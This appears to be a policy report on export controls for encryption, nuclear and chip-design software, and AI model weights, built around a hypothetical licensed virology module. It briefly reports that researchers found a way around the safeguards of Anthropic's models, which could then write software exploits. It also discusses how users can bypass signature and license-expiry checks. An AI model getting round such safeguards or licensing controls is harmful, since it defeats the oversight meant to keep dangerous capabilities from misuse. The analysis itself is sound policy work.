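The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the router as controlled from the start if its activation does not use a secure mechanism. A router that could be activated with the same password as every other router would presumably be controlled too, because the password would not be bound to one item or one customer. BIS's explanation does not specify how secure the mechanism must be, such as how long it should withstand an attacker. The exemption began as a note to 5A002.a, and BIS later moved it into the entry without changing its scope.

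Cisco, a maker of network equipment, uses keys of this kind. On some of its large switches, the HSECK9 key, which enables export-controlled features, works with only one chassis and requires an authorisation code from Cisco. According to Cisco's guide to one of its routers, the administrator requests the code, the router installs it for its own model and serial number, and a message confirms that the router now allows export-controlled features.

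In an earlier generation of Cisco routers, the license key lifted a limit on encryption. Without it, according to Cisco, a router could run at most 225 encrypted connections and encrypt 85 megabits per second in each direction. Smaller models could not exceed these export limits, so Cisco offered no such license for them. The routers could always encrypt, so their encryption was not dormant in the sense of the rule. A manufacturer can therefore also license the amount of a capability, though this is harder to imagine for knowledge of virology than for network speed.

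### The encryption rules today

License Exception ENC sorts encryption by how easily it could be built into other products and by who would receive it. It never covers exports to a small group of embargoed countries. In the table, "listed countries" are the favoured countries that may also receive open interfaces.

| Item | Before the first export | Customers allowed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
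| Most finished products | The company classifies the product itself | Any, outside embargoed countries | A yearly list of products |
| Chips, cryptographic libraries, toolkits and CSPs | BIS classifies the item, with a 30-day wait for customers outside the listed countries | Any, outside embargoed countries | The company keeps records |
| High-capacity network equipment | The same | Any in the listed countries; elsewhere, private customers and less sensitive government bodies | Sales reports every six months |
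| Products with an open interface | BIS must have received a classification request | Only those located or headquartered in listed countries | Sales reports every six months |

Finished products get the easiest terms. A product that meets the tests for the *mass market* is classified under a different code and is no longer subject to encryption-specific controls. Toolkits and modules get more scrutiny because buyers can build them into their own products. The rule still mentions cryptographic service providers, about a quarter of a century after Microsoft needed a scheme to export the interface they plug into.

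The scrutiny mostly ends with the component, though. A foreign company that builds an American encryption library into its own product does not need a new review if BIS has already classified and authorised the library and the company has not changed the library's cryptography. The same applies to foreign products designed to work with American ones through a cryptographic interface.

BIS also distinguishes between government customers. Its list of "more sensitive" bodies includes parliaments, central banks, prisons and state research laboratories as well as armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. Outside the listed countries, the exception allows high-capacity network equipment to go to "less sensitive" government bodies but not to "more sensitive" ones. The restriction still applies after delivery, so a private buyer may not simply pass the equipment to its own government.

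In these reports, exporters give the government the name and address of each recipient of the more sensitive items, or of the reseller if they did not collect the final customer's details. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters of open-interface products and unpublished source code to name foreign manufacturers outside the listed countries that will use the item in products for sale, and to describe those products if they can. Anonymous free downloads are exempt because the exporter cannot identify the recipients.

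Key length was much disputed in the 1990s but now matters much less. A company does not need a new classification to lengthen the key in a product BIS has already classified, though for the more sensitive items it has to certify that it has changed nothing else about the encryption.

People who publish encryption source code for free still sometimes have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as they did in 2000. Under BIS guidance, a product does not qualify for the exemption for public code merely because it contains or calls published encryption code. The company has made a new item and has to assess the whole of it under the rules. A commercial module can therefore be controlled even when the cipher in it is freely available.

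### Where the design held and where it broke

Because Windows and Java accepted only signed encryption modules, the companies could export both without the government treating them as a way for anyone to add strong encryption. Rivals could still write modules for them. The signing requirement also restrained ordinary software vendors, who could hardly sell a foreign bank a strong encryption module that required tampering with Windows on every computer. Tim Dierks (1999) explained on the Bugtraq mailing list that the scheme existed to prevent users overseas from building and installing strong encryption libraries, and the inconvenience was probably enough to stop most of them.

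Windows checked these modules on the user's own computer, using public keys. In 1999 Andrew Fernandes of Cryptonym, a security company, found that Windows contained two such keys, the second named _NSAKEY. He said this was a back door for the NSA. Microsoft denied it and said the name reflected the agency's role in reviewing encryption exports. Dierks was also sceptical, because a key that verifies a module does not give anyone a way to install it on a user's computer.

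Fernandes had also found a more practical weakness. Users could easily remove or replace the second key, according to the Cryptonym press release that Linux Today published. Gilmore explained that overwriting Microsoft's main key would stop the standard Microsoft modules from loading, but users who overwrote the second key with their own could sign any encryption they liked and load it alongside those modules. The person who controlled the computer could change which signatures it trusted, so nobody had to forge one.

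Java has the same weakness. SourceForge's *FakeSigningProvider* replaces a certificate built into Oracle's Java with the developer's own, and its stated purpose is to let developers do without Oracle's signature. The policy files were even weaker once anyone could edit them.

Users could also avoid CryptoAPI by running a program that included its own ciphers, such as PGP. The signature requirement therefore covered only encryption designed to work inside someone else's product.

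A general AI model with published weights is open to anyone's modules from the beginning, because its users can remove any signature check. A cautious laboratory could still use signatures to confirm that a module was genuine, but they could not keep other people's modules out.

### What the scheme bound

All of these designs focused on who received the encryption. Vendors had to check where their modules were going, and Cisco issues its key to a particular customer for a particular machine. The checks could be fairly minimal. In 2000, the Commerce Department said that a website selling restricted encryption should check that the visitor's internet address did not belong to a foreign government and ask the visitor to confirm that the software was not for government use.

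Once the customer had the module, nobody controlled what it encrypted. The same cipher would protect a hospital's records or a smuggler's accounts. Microsoft's certificate made the vendor legally responsible for possible end uses, but the vendor had no technical means of finding out how the module was used.

In a few cases, today's rules restrict exports based on the customer's intended use. License Exception ENC does not cover certain codebreaking and hacking tools if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use them on computer systems without the owner's permission. The test applies at the time of export or transfer, so it does not oblige the exporter to monitor the customer afterward.

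Other products escape the main encryption controls because they can do only one job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Decontrol* lists equipment specially designed for and limited to banking, some smart cards that nobody can reprogram, and devices that encrypt only over short wireless links. Manufacturers achieve this by leaving out the encryption's other possible uses. This works for a bank card because a payment looks different from a private message, but it would be much harder with dual-use knowledge such as virology.

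## Controlled software that runs on the customer's own machine

The companies that exported encryption modules had little involvement with them after delivery. Suppliers of some nuclear and chip-design programs also send customers working copies, but they try to control the use of those copies for years. The US center that distributes nuclear software licenses each user by name, for one purpose and one employer. Chip-design companies sell license keys that expire.

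### Who can get MCNP

The program MCNP simulates how neutrons and other particles travel through matter. Engineers use it to design reactors and radiation shielding, and it also has medical uses. FedScoop's *Cloud server an avenue for foreign nationals* quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, who said MCNP was not a complete tool for designing a nuclear weapon but could do calculations that would help. Sara Pozzi, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, was unsure why anyone saw a risk, but supposed the code could in principle calculate the mass and shape of a critical assembly, an arrangement of enough nuclear material to sustain a chain reaction.

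Los Alamos National Laboratory develops MCNP, and the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes it. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2024) reports that more than 26,000 copies of MCNP have been distributed since 2010. Across its whole collection, RSICC has over 15,000 active customers in more than 100 countries.

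The Department of Energy, not the Commerce Department, controls exports of MCNP, under the Part 810 regulation. Appendix A to the regulation lists the countries that get the easiest terms. RSICC sends MCNP only to US persons and citizens of those countries unless the applicant has a specific authorisation. Applicants must declare every citizenship they hold, and anyone with even one from an unlisted country needs that authorisation.

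Applicants register with their employer's email and postal addresses and declare who funds the work. For each program, they write a detailed statement of intended use in the first person, because regulators want to know what each individual will do with it. The statement must mention any work on the nuclear fuel cycle, nuclear-powered ships or spacecraft. RSICC checks the employer against government lists of barred parties, and the request goes through export control and nonproliferation reviews. Most customers pay $940, or $1,182 if the reviews are more extensive, but nuclear engineering departments at American universities pay nothing.

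### What the user signs

Under RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code*, only the named person may use the program, for the stated purpose and while working for the named organisation. The user may copy it only for backup. In RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*, the user also promises that the work is not connected with weapons of mass destruction, or with military or space projects that the US government has not approved.

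These terms cover much of what went wrong in the virology example. Since February 2015, a license has lapsed when the user changes employer or purpose. To get a new license, a researcher who moves to another laboratory has to send RSICC photographs of the broken DVDs and a statement that the software is off their computers. This requirement only affects people who want another license. RSICC has also switched to downloads for most customers, who may have no disc to destroy.

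RSICC also has rules for shared computers. A cluster outside the United States must be in an Appendix A country, and its operator must send RSICC a list of users every year. A system administrator who could open the files needs a license for that exact version, even if they aren't allowed to run the program. Much of the checking therefore falls to institutions that have a reputation and export privileges to protect. UFIT Research Computing's *MCNP Policies*, for example, requires each member of a research group to submit their RSICC authorisation before using MCNP on the University of Florida's cluster.

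RSICC normally sends only the *executable*, a version that a computer can run but people cannot easily read or change. Applicants who want the source code must explain why, and those who are not US persons also need approval from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. With the source code, a user could change what the program calculates or build it into another program. AI weights are as hard to read as an executable, but users can alter them by fine-tuning, so a developer that distributes a module's weights has no obvious equivalent of sending only the executable.

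### Refusals and investigations

Timothy Valentine, RSICC's director, told FedScoop that citizens of Russia, India and China normally could not get MCNP. RSICC set up a server at Oak Ridge that let some of them run it remotely instead of getting a copy. The server has no connection to the laboratory's other computers, it keeps a copy of all input and output, and its executables run only on that machine. Only 80 people had access when FedScoop reported on it.

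A few of Pozzi's foreign students who lacked access instead used Geant4, an open-source toolkit that often gives similar results but takes much longer to run. Valentine acknowledged that the Russians had codes like MCNP, though he thought many of the alternatives were less thoroughly validated.

It is hard to know how often MCNP itself leaks. Valentine's 2024 slides mention that the FBI, the Energy Department's inspector general and the Attorney General's Office have used RSICC's license records to investigate its customers, but give no details of the cases. RSICC's terms describe no technical lock on ordinary copies. With so many copies in circulation, some have probably reached people RSICC would have refused. License records help investigators who already suspect someone, but they would not reveal that a licensed user had passed on a copy.

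### License servers and feature keys

Chip designers use *electronic design automation* (EDA) software to lay out, simulate and check circuits before a factory makes them. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, held 74 percent of the world market in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Their tools run on the customer's computers but need a valid license key.

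The customer usually installs a *license server*, a program on its own network that keeps track of what it has paid for. Synopsys' *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* covers a common one, FlexNet. The vendor sends a license file with a line for each *feature*, which may be a whole tool or one option within it. According to an old manual on IBM's site, each line contains the feature's name, the vendor's program that manages it, the version, an expiry date, the number of licenses and a key. The key is a code that depends on the other entries, so the customer cannot simply type in a later date.

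Suppose a company buys ten licenses for a circuit simulator, valid until the end of December. When an engineer starts the simulator, it contacts a license server, which checks the license file and marks one of the ten as in use. An eleventh engineer has to wait until someone finishes. On 1 January the simulator no longer starts for anyone, although it is still installed. The same installation may include an advanced checking tool that the company has not bought. The tool does not run because the license file has no valid entry for it. If the company buys it later, the vendor sends a new license file.

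The keys resemble the cryptographic activation keys for routers, except that the vendor has to keep renewing them. Synopsys contracts typically last two to three and a half years, with a new key each year, according to a Chinese report that TrendForce summarised. A customer therefore needs a new key from the vendor at least once a year to keep using software it already has.

A December 2024 BIS rule (Federal Register, 2024) gives a license key the same ECCN as the software it opens and applies the same licensing requirements to both. If the government blacklists a customer that has already installed a program, the vendor needs an export license to send the next key. The rule does not cover keys that unlock dormant functions, for which BIS already had separate policies.

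### The 2025 order on chip-design software

On 23 May 2025, BIS told Cadence that it needed a license to send certain chip-design software and technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. The company's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, cites an unacceptable risk of military use. The letter covered products under codes 3D991 and 3E991, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so most Chinese companies had been able to buy them without an export license. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) reports that three major vendors received letters.

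Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and new orders from 29 May, the Taipei Times (2025) reported, citing an internal letter that Reuters had seen. It also shut Chinese customers out of its support website. The halt applied to people working in China for global companies too. Cadence's software and Siemens's Calibre tool were no longer available for download in China that day, according to a source at a Chinese chip designer cited in Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025).

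Installed copies kept working, but under the December 2024 rule Synopsys would have needed an export license for each renewal key, including those it owed under existing contracts. Without these licenses, most copies would have stopped within about a year. The Chinese report that TrendForce summarised was therefore probably too optimistic in predicting that customers would keep using their tools until their contracts ended, and perhaps afterwards without updates. By mid-June Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and reusable circuit designs, but not of its main software.

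The keys were never needed for this, because BIS rescinded the order on 2 July, less than six weeks after the letter to Cadence, and Synopsys (2025) said it was restoring access. That was too little time for Chinese companies to replace tools they depended on heavily, but the order gave them a reason to invest in domestic ones, which they had already begun to develop. Caixin reports that Huawei and several Chinese software firms had developed a tool for older chips, 14 nanometres and above, by March 2023.

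China's government could also respond, for example through its antitrust regulator, which had reportedly delayed Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, another software company. The US government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy in this period, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). An approved laboratory that relied on renewable keys for its virology module could lose access because of a trade dispute, even if it had followed every rule.

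### How Cadence's tools reached a military university

Later in July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to an export conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in penalties and forfeiture over sales made before the May order. BIS had added China's National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers the US government linked to nuclear weapons research, to its blacklist, the Entity List, in February 2015. For more than five years afterwards, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the university through a customer called Central South CAD Center.

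BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes many warning signs. The customer's address did not exist but closely matched one on the university's campus, where Cadence's engineers installed equipment. In 2015 an employee told colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". When Cadence checked the customer's credit in 2020, staff could find nothing about it in English or Chinese, but Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. Hardware, software and designs worth about $45 million reached the university in this way.

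Cadence's lawyers stopped the sales in September 2020. Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's software and circuit designs to Phytium, a chip company that shared some of the customer's staff. One Cadence employee described Phytium as "the same customer". Transferring a contract to a related company is an easy way around a license that names its holder.

License keys worked better in another part of the case. Between 2016 and 2021, three companies on the Entity List (Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron) downloaded software through gaps in Cadence's systems. The downloads were illegal exports, but Cadence had stopped doing business with the companies and never gave them the keys for most of the software, so they could not use most of it. Keys gave no such protection against the military university, because Cadence was treating it as a paying customer.

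Some Cadence staff who dealt with the university earned commission on sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*. RSICC only recovers its costs, so it has less reason to overlook doubts about an applicant. A company selling AI modules would have incentives closer to Cadence's, which is a reason to have someone else vet its customers.

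### Which of these holds would work on AI weights

An AI developer could copy much of RSICC's system by licensing named users at institutions that stand to lose future access, funding or reputation, and by requiring each institution to report who uses the module. A virology module would probably have far fewer users than MCNP, so they would be easier to vet and visit. These controls would discourage carelessness at an approved laboratory but would do little to stop an employee who intended to steal the module. A single leak could also matter more, because an outsider can run a copied module without the laboratory's help.

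Users of a virology module would depend on the vendor less than chip designers do. Chip designers need updates as factories change their manufacturing processes, and technical help when a tool fails in the middle of a project. A virology module would still work years after the developer stopped supporting it. Honest laboratories might keep to the license terms to get the next, better version, but someone planning a weapon needs only one version that is good enough.

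License expiry is the hardest feature to reproduce for AI modules. In chip design, the same program does the work and checks the key, so a customer who wanted to remove the check would have to modify a large, complicated executable and then trust it with an expensive chip. Model weights are only data, so a user could load them into a program that ignored the expiry date. The developer could encrypt the module and issue a new key each year, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a user who controls the computer could save them at that point. Enforcing an expiry date would therefore require hardware that runs the module without exposing its weights to the owner.

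## What export rules now say about AI models and weights

US export rules do not cover model weights that a developer has published, but sending unpublished weights to even a single foreign laboratory counts as an export. The Commerce Department wrote a rule for unpublished weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and in June 2026 it used a letter to one company instead. China has since drafted controls that treat a model as exported when it runs on a foreign customer's machines, but not when it runs on the developer's.

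### Published weights

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Published material is not subject to the EAR, and the owner needs no license to publish it. The section's examples include library books, conferences open to the public and websites that anyone can visit. If a developer posts weights on such a site, people in both the United States and China may download them.

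This exclusion makes sense for research papers, but with AI it oddly means that developers have fewer export duties the more widely they distribute a model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

BIS could narrow the exclusion for published material, as it has done before. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after its owner publishes it, as do files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun. BIS has made no such exception for model weights.

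The condition about passing material on may also matter, because some developers publish weights under terms that limit who may use or redistribute them. It is unclear how restrictive those terms can be before the weights no longer count as published. A module released only to approved laboratories is clearly unpublished.

### The short life of 4E091

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a license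 for every country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

The E in the code marks technology, whereas software entries have a D. BIS had therefore put weights in the same group as blueprints and technical know-how. This matters for foreign employees because deemed export rules cover technology and source code but not executable programs.

The control also applied to foreign companies. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), weights produced abroad came under the EAR if the data centre that produced them was subject to the EAR because of its controlled chips. Fine-tuning or compressing a foreign model did not free it from the control. Cloud companies that helped train such a model for a customer outside a short list of allied countries had to ask whether the customer meant to export it, and warn the customer that it might need a license.

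An exception covered companies located and headquartered in the allied countries. Companies headquartered there could also store the weights in most other countries if the facility met certain security guidelines. This was the closest the United States came to a general rule on local deployment. It covered where a company kept the weights and how well it secured them, but not how it used them.

4E091 would probably not have covered a virology module. Its threshold applied to the computing used to train a model, and training a small module for a published base model would take far less than 10^26 operations. The clause on fine-tuning was written for altered versions of controlled models and did not settle how to classify an adapter shipped as a separate file.

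Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the new rule removes 4E091.

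BIS has not replaced it. The November rule's changes concern chips and data centres, and the control list now appears to have no entry that names model weights. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, but unless they fit an entry written for something else, they fall into the catch-all class EAR99.

The November rule is instead meant to limit who can train powerful models. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer belongs to an American company. A vaccine laboratory in Thailand could therefore need an American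 license for its computers but not for the model it runs on them.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. The letter required the company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

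Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using section 744.22, which concerns particular countries, to restrict all foreigners.

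Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. It could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam notes, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A developer that licensed a module to named laboratories could comply with such a letter more easily because it could collect its users' citizenships in advance, as the distributor of MCNP does, but it could stop only new deliveries.

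On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for general use, remained under the requirement. The government had in effect switched from judging users by nationality to approving organisations, which is also how a licensing scheme for modules would work.

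Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. By then Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had sued and asked a federal court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. With the models available again, the case may end without a ruling on that point, much as Bernstein's did after the encryption rules changed.

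### Is remote access an export?

Legion's case depends partly on what counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that an American company could let foreigners use its software over the internet without exporting anything. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the foreigners must not be able to download the software or receive any code, software license key or controlled technology. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years.

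The letter to Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as a release of controlled technology. A practical argument for this view is that a foreign spy can get a working exploit from a hosted model even if the weights never leave the country. The opinions dated from a time when most hosted programs did calculations on the customer's own data, whereas a model that writes exploits on request supplies much more than computing power.

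The legal case is weaker. The 2018 act defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and the letter did not identify an item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. The November rule avoided the question by restricting chip exports to data centres based on whom those data centres serve. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position without reversing it.

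A hosted model's answers could be exports even under the old opinions, because those opinions don't cover users who receive controlled technology. If a virology model gave a foreign user detailed instructions for producing a virus on the control list, the instructions themselves might need a license. It is unclear whether the law would treat the developer or the person who wrote the prompt as the exporter.

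The dispute over whether remote access counts as an export also affects the choice between hosting and local deployment. If it does not count, a developer can serve a foreign laboratory from its own computers without the license that a local copy might need. Hosting then has a legal advantage, and it also leaves the developer with more control. If remote access does count, hosting loses that advantage and foreign laboratories have one more reason to ask for a copy.

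### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order does not require a license, but Conner argues that it has become a licensing system in practice. The government had shown what it could do to a company whose release worried it. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were.

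Conner's description is partly right. A company that can lose a product overnight has good reason to treat a request as an order. But OpenAI called its limit a short-term step, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks. The more serious problem is that the administration has not released the framework, whereas a normal licensing system publishes its criteria. Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether companies in it may also share models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

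An encryption exporter can look up its product and its customer's country before signing a contract, but the developer of a virology module could find nothing about weights on the control list and still be told by letter after delivery that it needs a license.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's text (商务部, 2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biotechnology. The additions were a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

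Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. Foreign control became an issue when Manus, which built its AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale, as Rong (荣, 2026) recounts in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article on the "AI ban" in the magazine South Reviews.

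According to Rong, the technology behind a large model falls on the restricted list if it meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which is roughly the number of its weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Models of any size are also restricted if they were trained on data the government classes as important, and those trained on "core" data may not leave the country. The United States had set the same 10^26 figure and then abandoned it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

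The limits make little difference for most of these models, because their developers have published the weights and the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it is not exempt. New open releases would need an automatic license, which the ministry intends to issue almost as soon as a company files. According to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-media commentary account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and have completed open releases and licensing deals abroad.

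The draft is more explicit about local deployment than any American rule. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside (CCTV News, 央视新闻, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad counts as an export, but serving it through an API, website, app or subscription service does not, nor does putting a "lightweight" version on a user's own device. A company that runs the model in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic license, because the ministry considers this relatively controllable. Reuters noted that this would let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government monitored transfers of sensitive technology (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026).

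China's position on remote access therefore matches BIS's old opinions rather than Lutnick's letter. Its treatment of open releases has the same odd effect as the American exclusion. A Chinese developer could publish a restricted model worldwide under an automatic license, but would need an ordinary license to install it privately in one foreign hospital. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source AI, which has won Chinese developers many foreign users. But the rule disadvantages a company that wants to give a sensitive module only to customers it has checked.

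Some of the draft entries are based on dangerous abilities rather than size. Technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code is on the prohibited list, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list. The biotechnology entries also prohibit exports of certain technologies involving pathogens. These entries would suit a modular product better than a compute threshold would, because a regulator could apply them to just the part that provides the ability.

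### Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has a common control list for all member states, and no entry on it names AI model weights. As in the United States, the controls do not cover technology and software in the public domain. Authorities can still require a license for an unlisted item if they have told the exporter, or it already knows, that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The regulation defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so a download by one of them counts as an export. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export.

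Much of what is on the European and American control lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control and enforce the controls through their own laws. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is unlikely to agree on an entry for model weights soon. A similar body, the Australia Group, maintains the common list of dangerous viruses and related equipment.

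One existing Wassenaar entry could affect modules. Since 2013 the list has included software "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software, meaning programs that evade a computer's defences. A module trained only to write exploits fits that description much better than a general model that can write them among many other things, though a lawyer could argue that weights are not software. Separating a capability from a general model makes it easier for the developer to restrict, and could also make it easier for a government to classify.

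### Are weights speech?

If BIS required a license to publish weights, someone would challenge it under the First Amendment, as Bernstein challenged the encryption rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The case for protecting weights as speech starts with the encryption rulings. Developers publish weights partly so that other researchers can examine, compare and build on them, and much of what is known about how models work inside comes from models with published weights. People cannot read weights, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that even object code, which almost nobody reads, can be speech.

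The counterargument is that nobody reads weights the way cryptographers read Bernstein's source code. A training process sets the numbers, and even the developer has to run experiments to find out what a group of them does. Corley, who had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, also lost his case. The court upheld the ban because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The government could use the same defence for a rule against publishing weights that help people make viruses.

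The reply seems stronger on whether the government may restrict some weights at all. The challengers have the better argument on how it may do so, since Judge Fletcher's objections to the encryption licenses would apply to a similar system for weights. Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. The obvious protections are narrow standards, a firm deadline and prompt review by a judge. Current export law offers little of this, and the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court.

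A developer that licenses its virology module privately has a much weaker speech claim, because it is not trying to address the public. A conflict with speech rights would arise if a university group built a similar module and wanted to post it.

### Classifying the virology module

Suppose that the developer in the running example is American. Export law treats the parts of its product separately:

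| Part of the example | Position under the EAR | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Published base model | Not subject to the EAR | A new exception for weights, like those for encryption and gun files |
| Unpublished module | Subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99 unless it counts as technology for a listed virus | An is-informed letter or a temporary listing |
| Separately delivered key | Needs the same permission as the module it opens | A rule on dormant AI capabilities |
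| Foreign employee who can copy the module | A deemed export or reexport if the weights are technology | The employee's citizenship, or an exemption for regular staff |

The laboratory, its foreign staff and everyone else may download the base model. If the laboratory fine-tunes the model and keeps the new weights private, the exclusion for published weights no longer clearly covers them.

The module is much harder to classify. With 4E091 gone, the developer would look for an entry that covers the knowledge in the module. ECCN 1E001 includes technology for producing the viruses on the control list, and exporters need a license to send such technology to almost any country. A module that could guide someone through growing one of those viruses might qualify. But the EAR limits the entry to technology "required" for the purpose, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the controlled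 result. General skill in virology would probably not meet that test.

The developer could also argue that the module was trained only on published papers, which are not subject to the EAR. BIS could reply that the module itself is not public, and that it is useful because it selects and combines information scattered across those papers. Neither argument is clearly stronger, so a cautious developer would ask BIS for a formal classification before shipping the module.

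Even if the module were classified as EAR99, the developer would need a license if it knew that the module would help anyone make biological weapons. BIS could also require a license by letter, or place the module in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category that Mayer Brown suggests for AI models. Unlike a letter, the listing would be public, so other developers would know what worried the government.

If the developer sends the module encrypted, the export in practice happens when the laboratory gets the key. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending technology or software abroad with end-to-end encryption does not count as an export if only the intended recipient can decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Under section 734.19, a sender who knows that handing over a key would release the encrypted material without authorisation needs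 the same permission for the key as for the material. The developer can therefore deliver the file early and finish its checks later, as router makers do. It could not offer the encrypted module as a public download on the same terms, because copies would soon be stored in China.

The rule for the foreign employee depends on where the laboratory is. In the United States, giving the employee the weights would be a deemed export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, if the weights count as technology. A laboratory abroad would be making a deemed reexport if the employee came from a third country, but the EAR relaxes this for regular employees when the laboratory has its own authorization and meets certain conditions. If the module is EAR99, these transfers usually don't require a license.

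The laboratory could avoid much of the problem by running the module on a server that the employee can query but not copy from. Under BIS's old opinions, querying the module would not be a release unless the answers contained controlled technology, but under the reasoning of the Anthropic letter, it might be one even without it.

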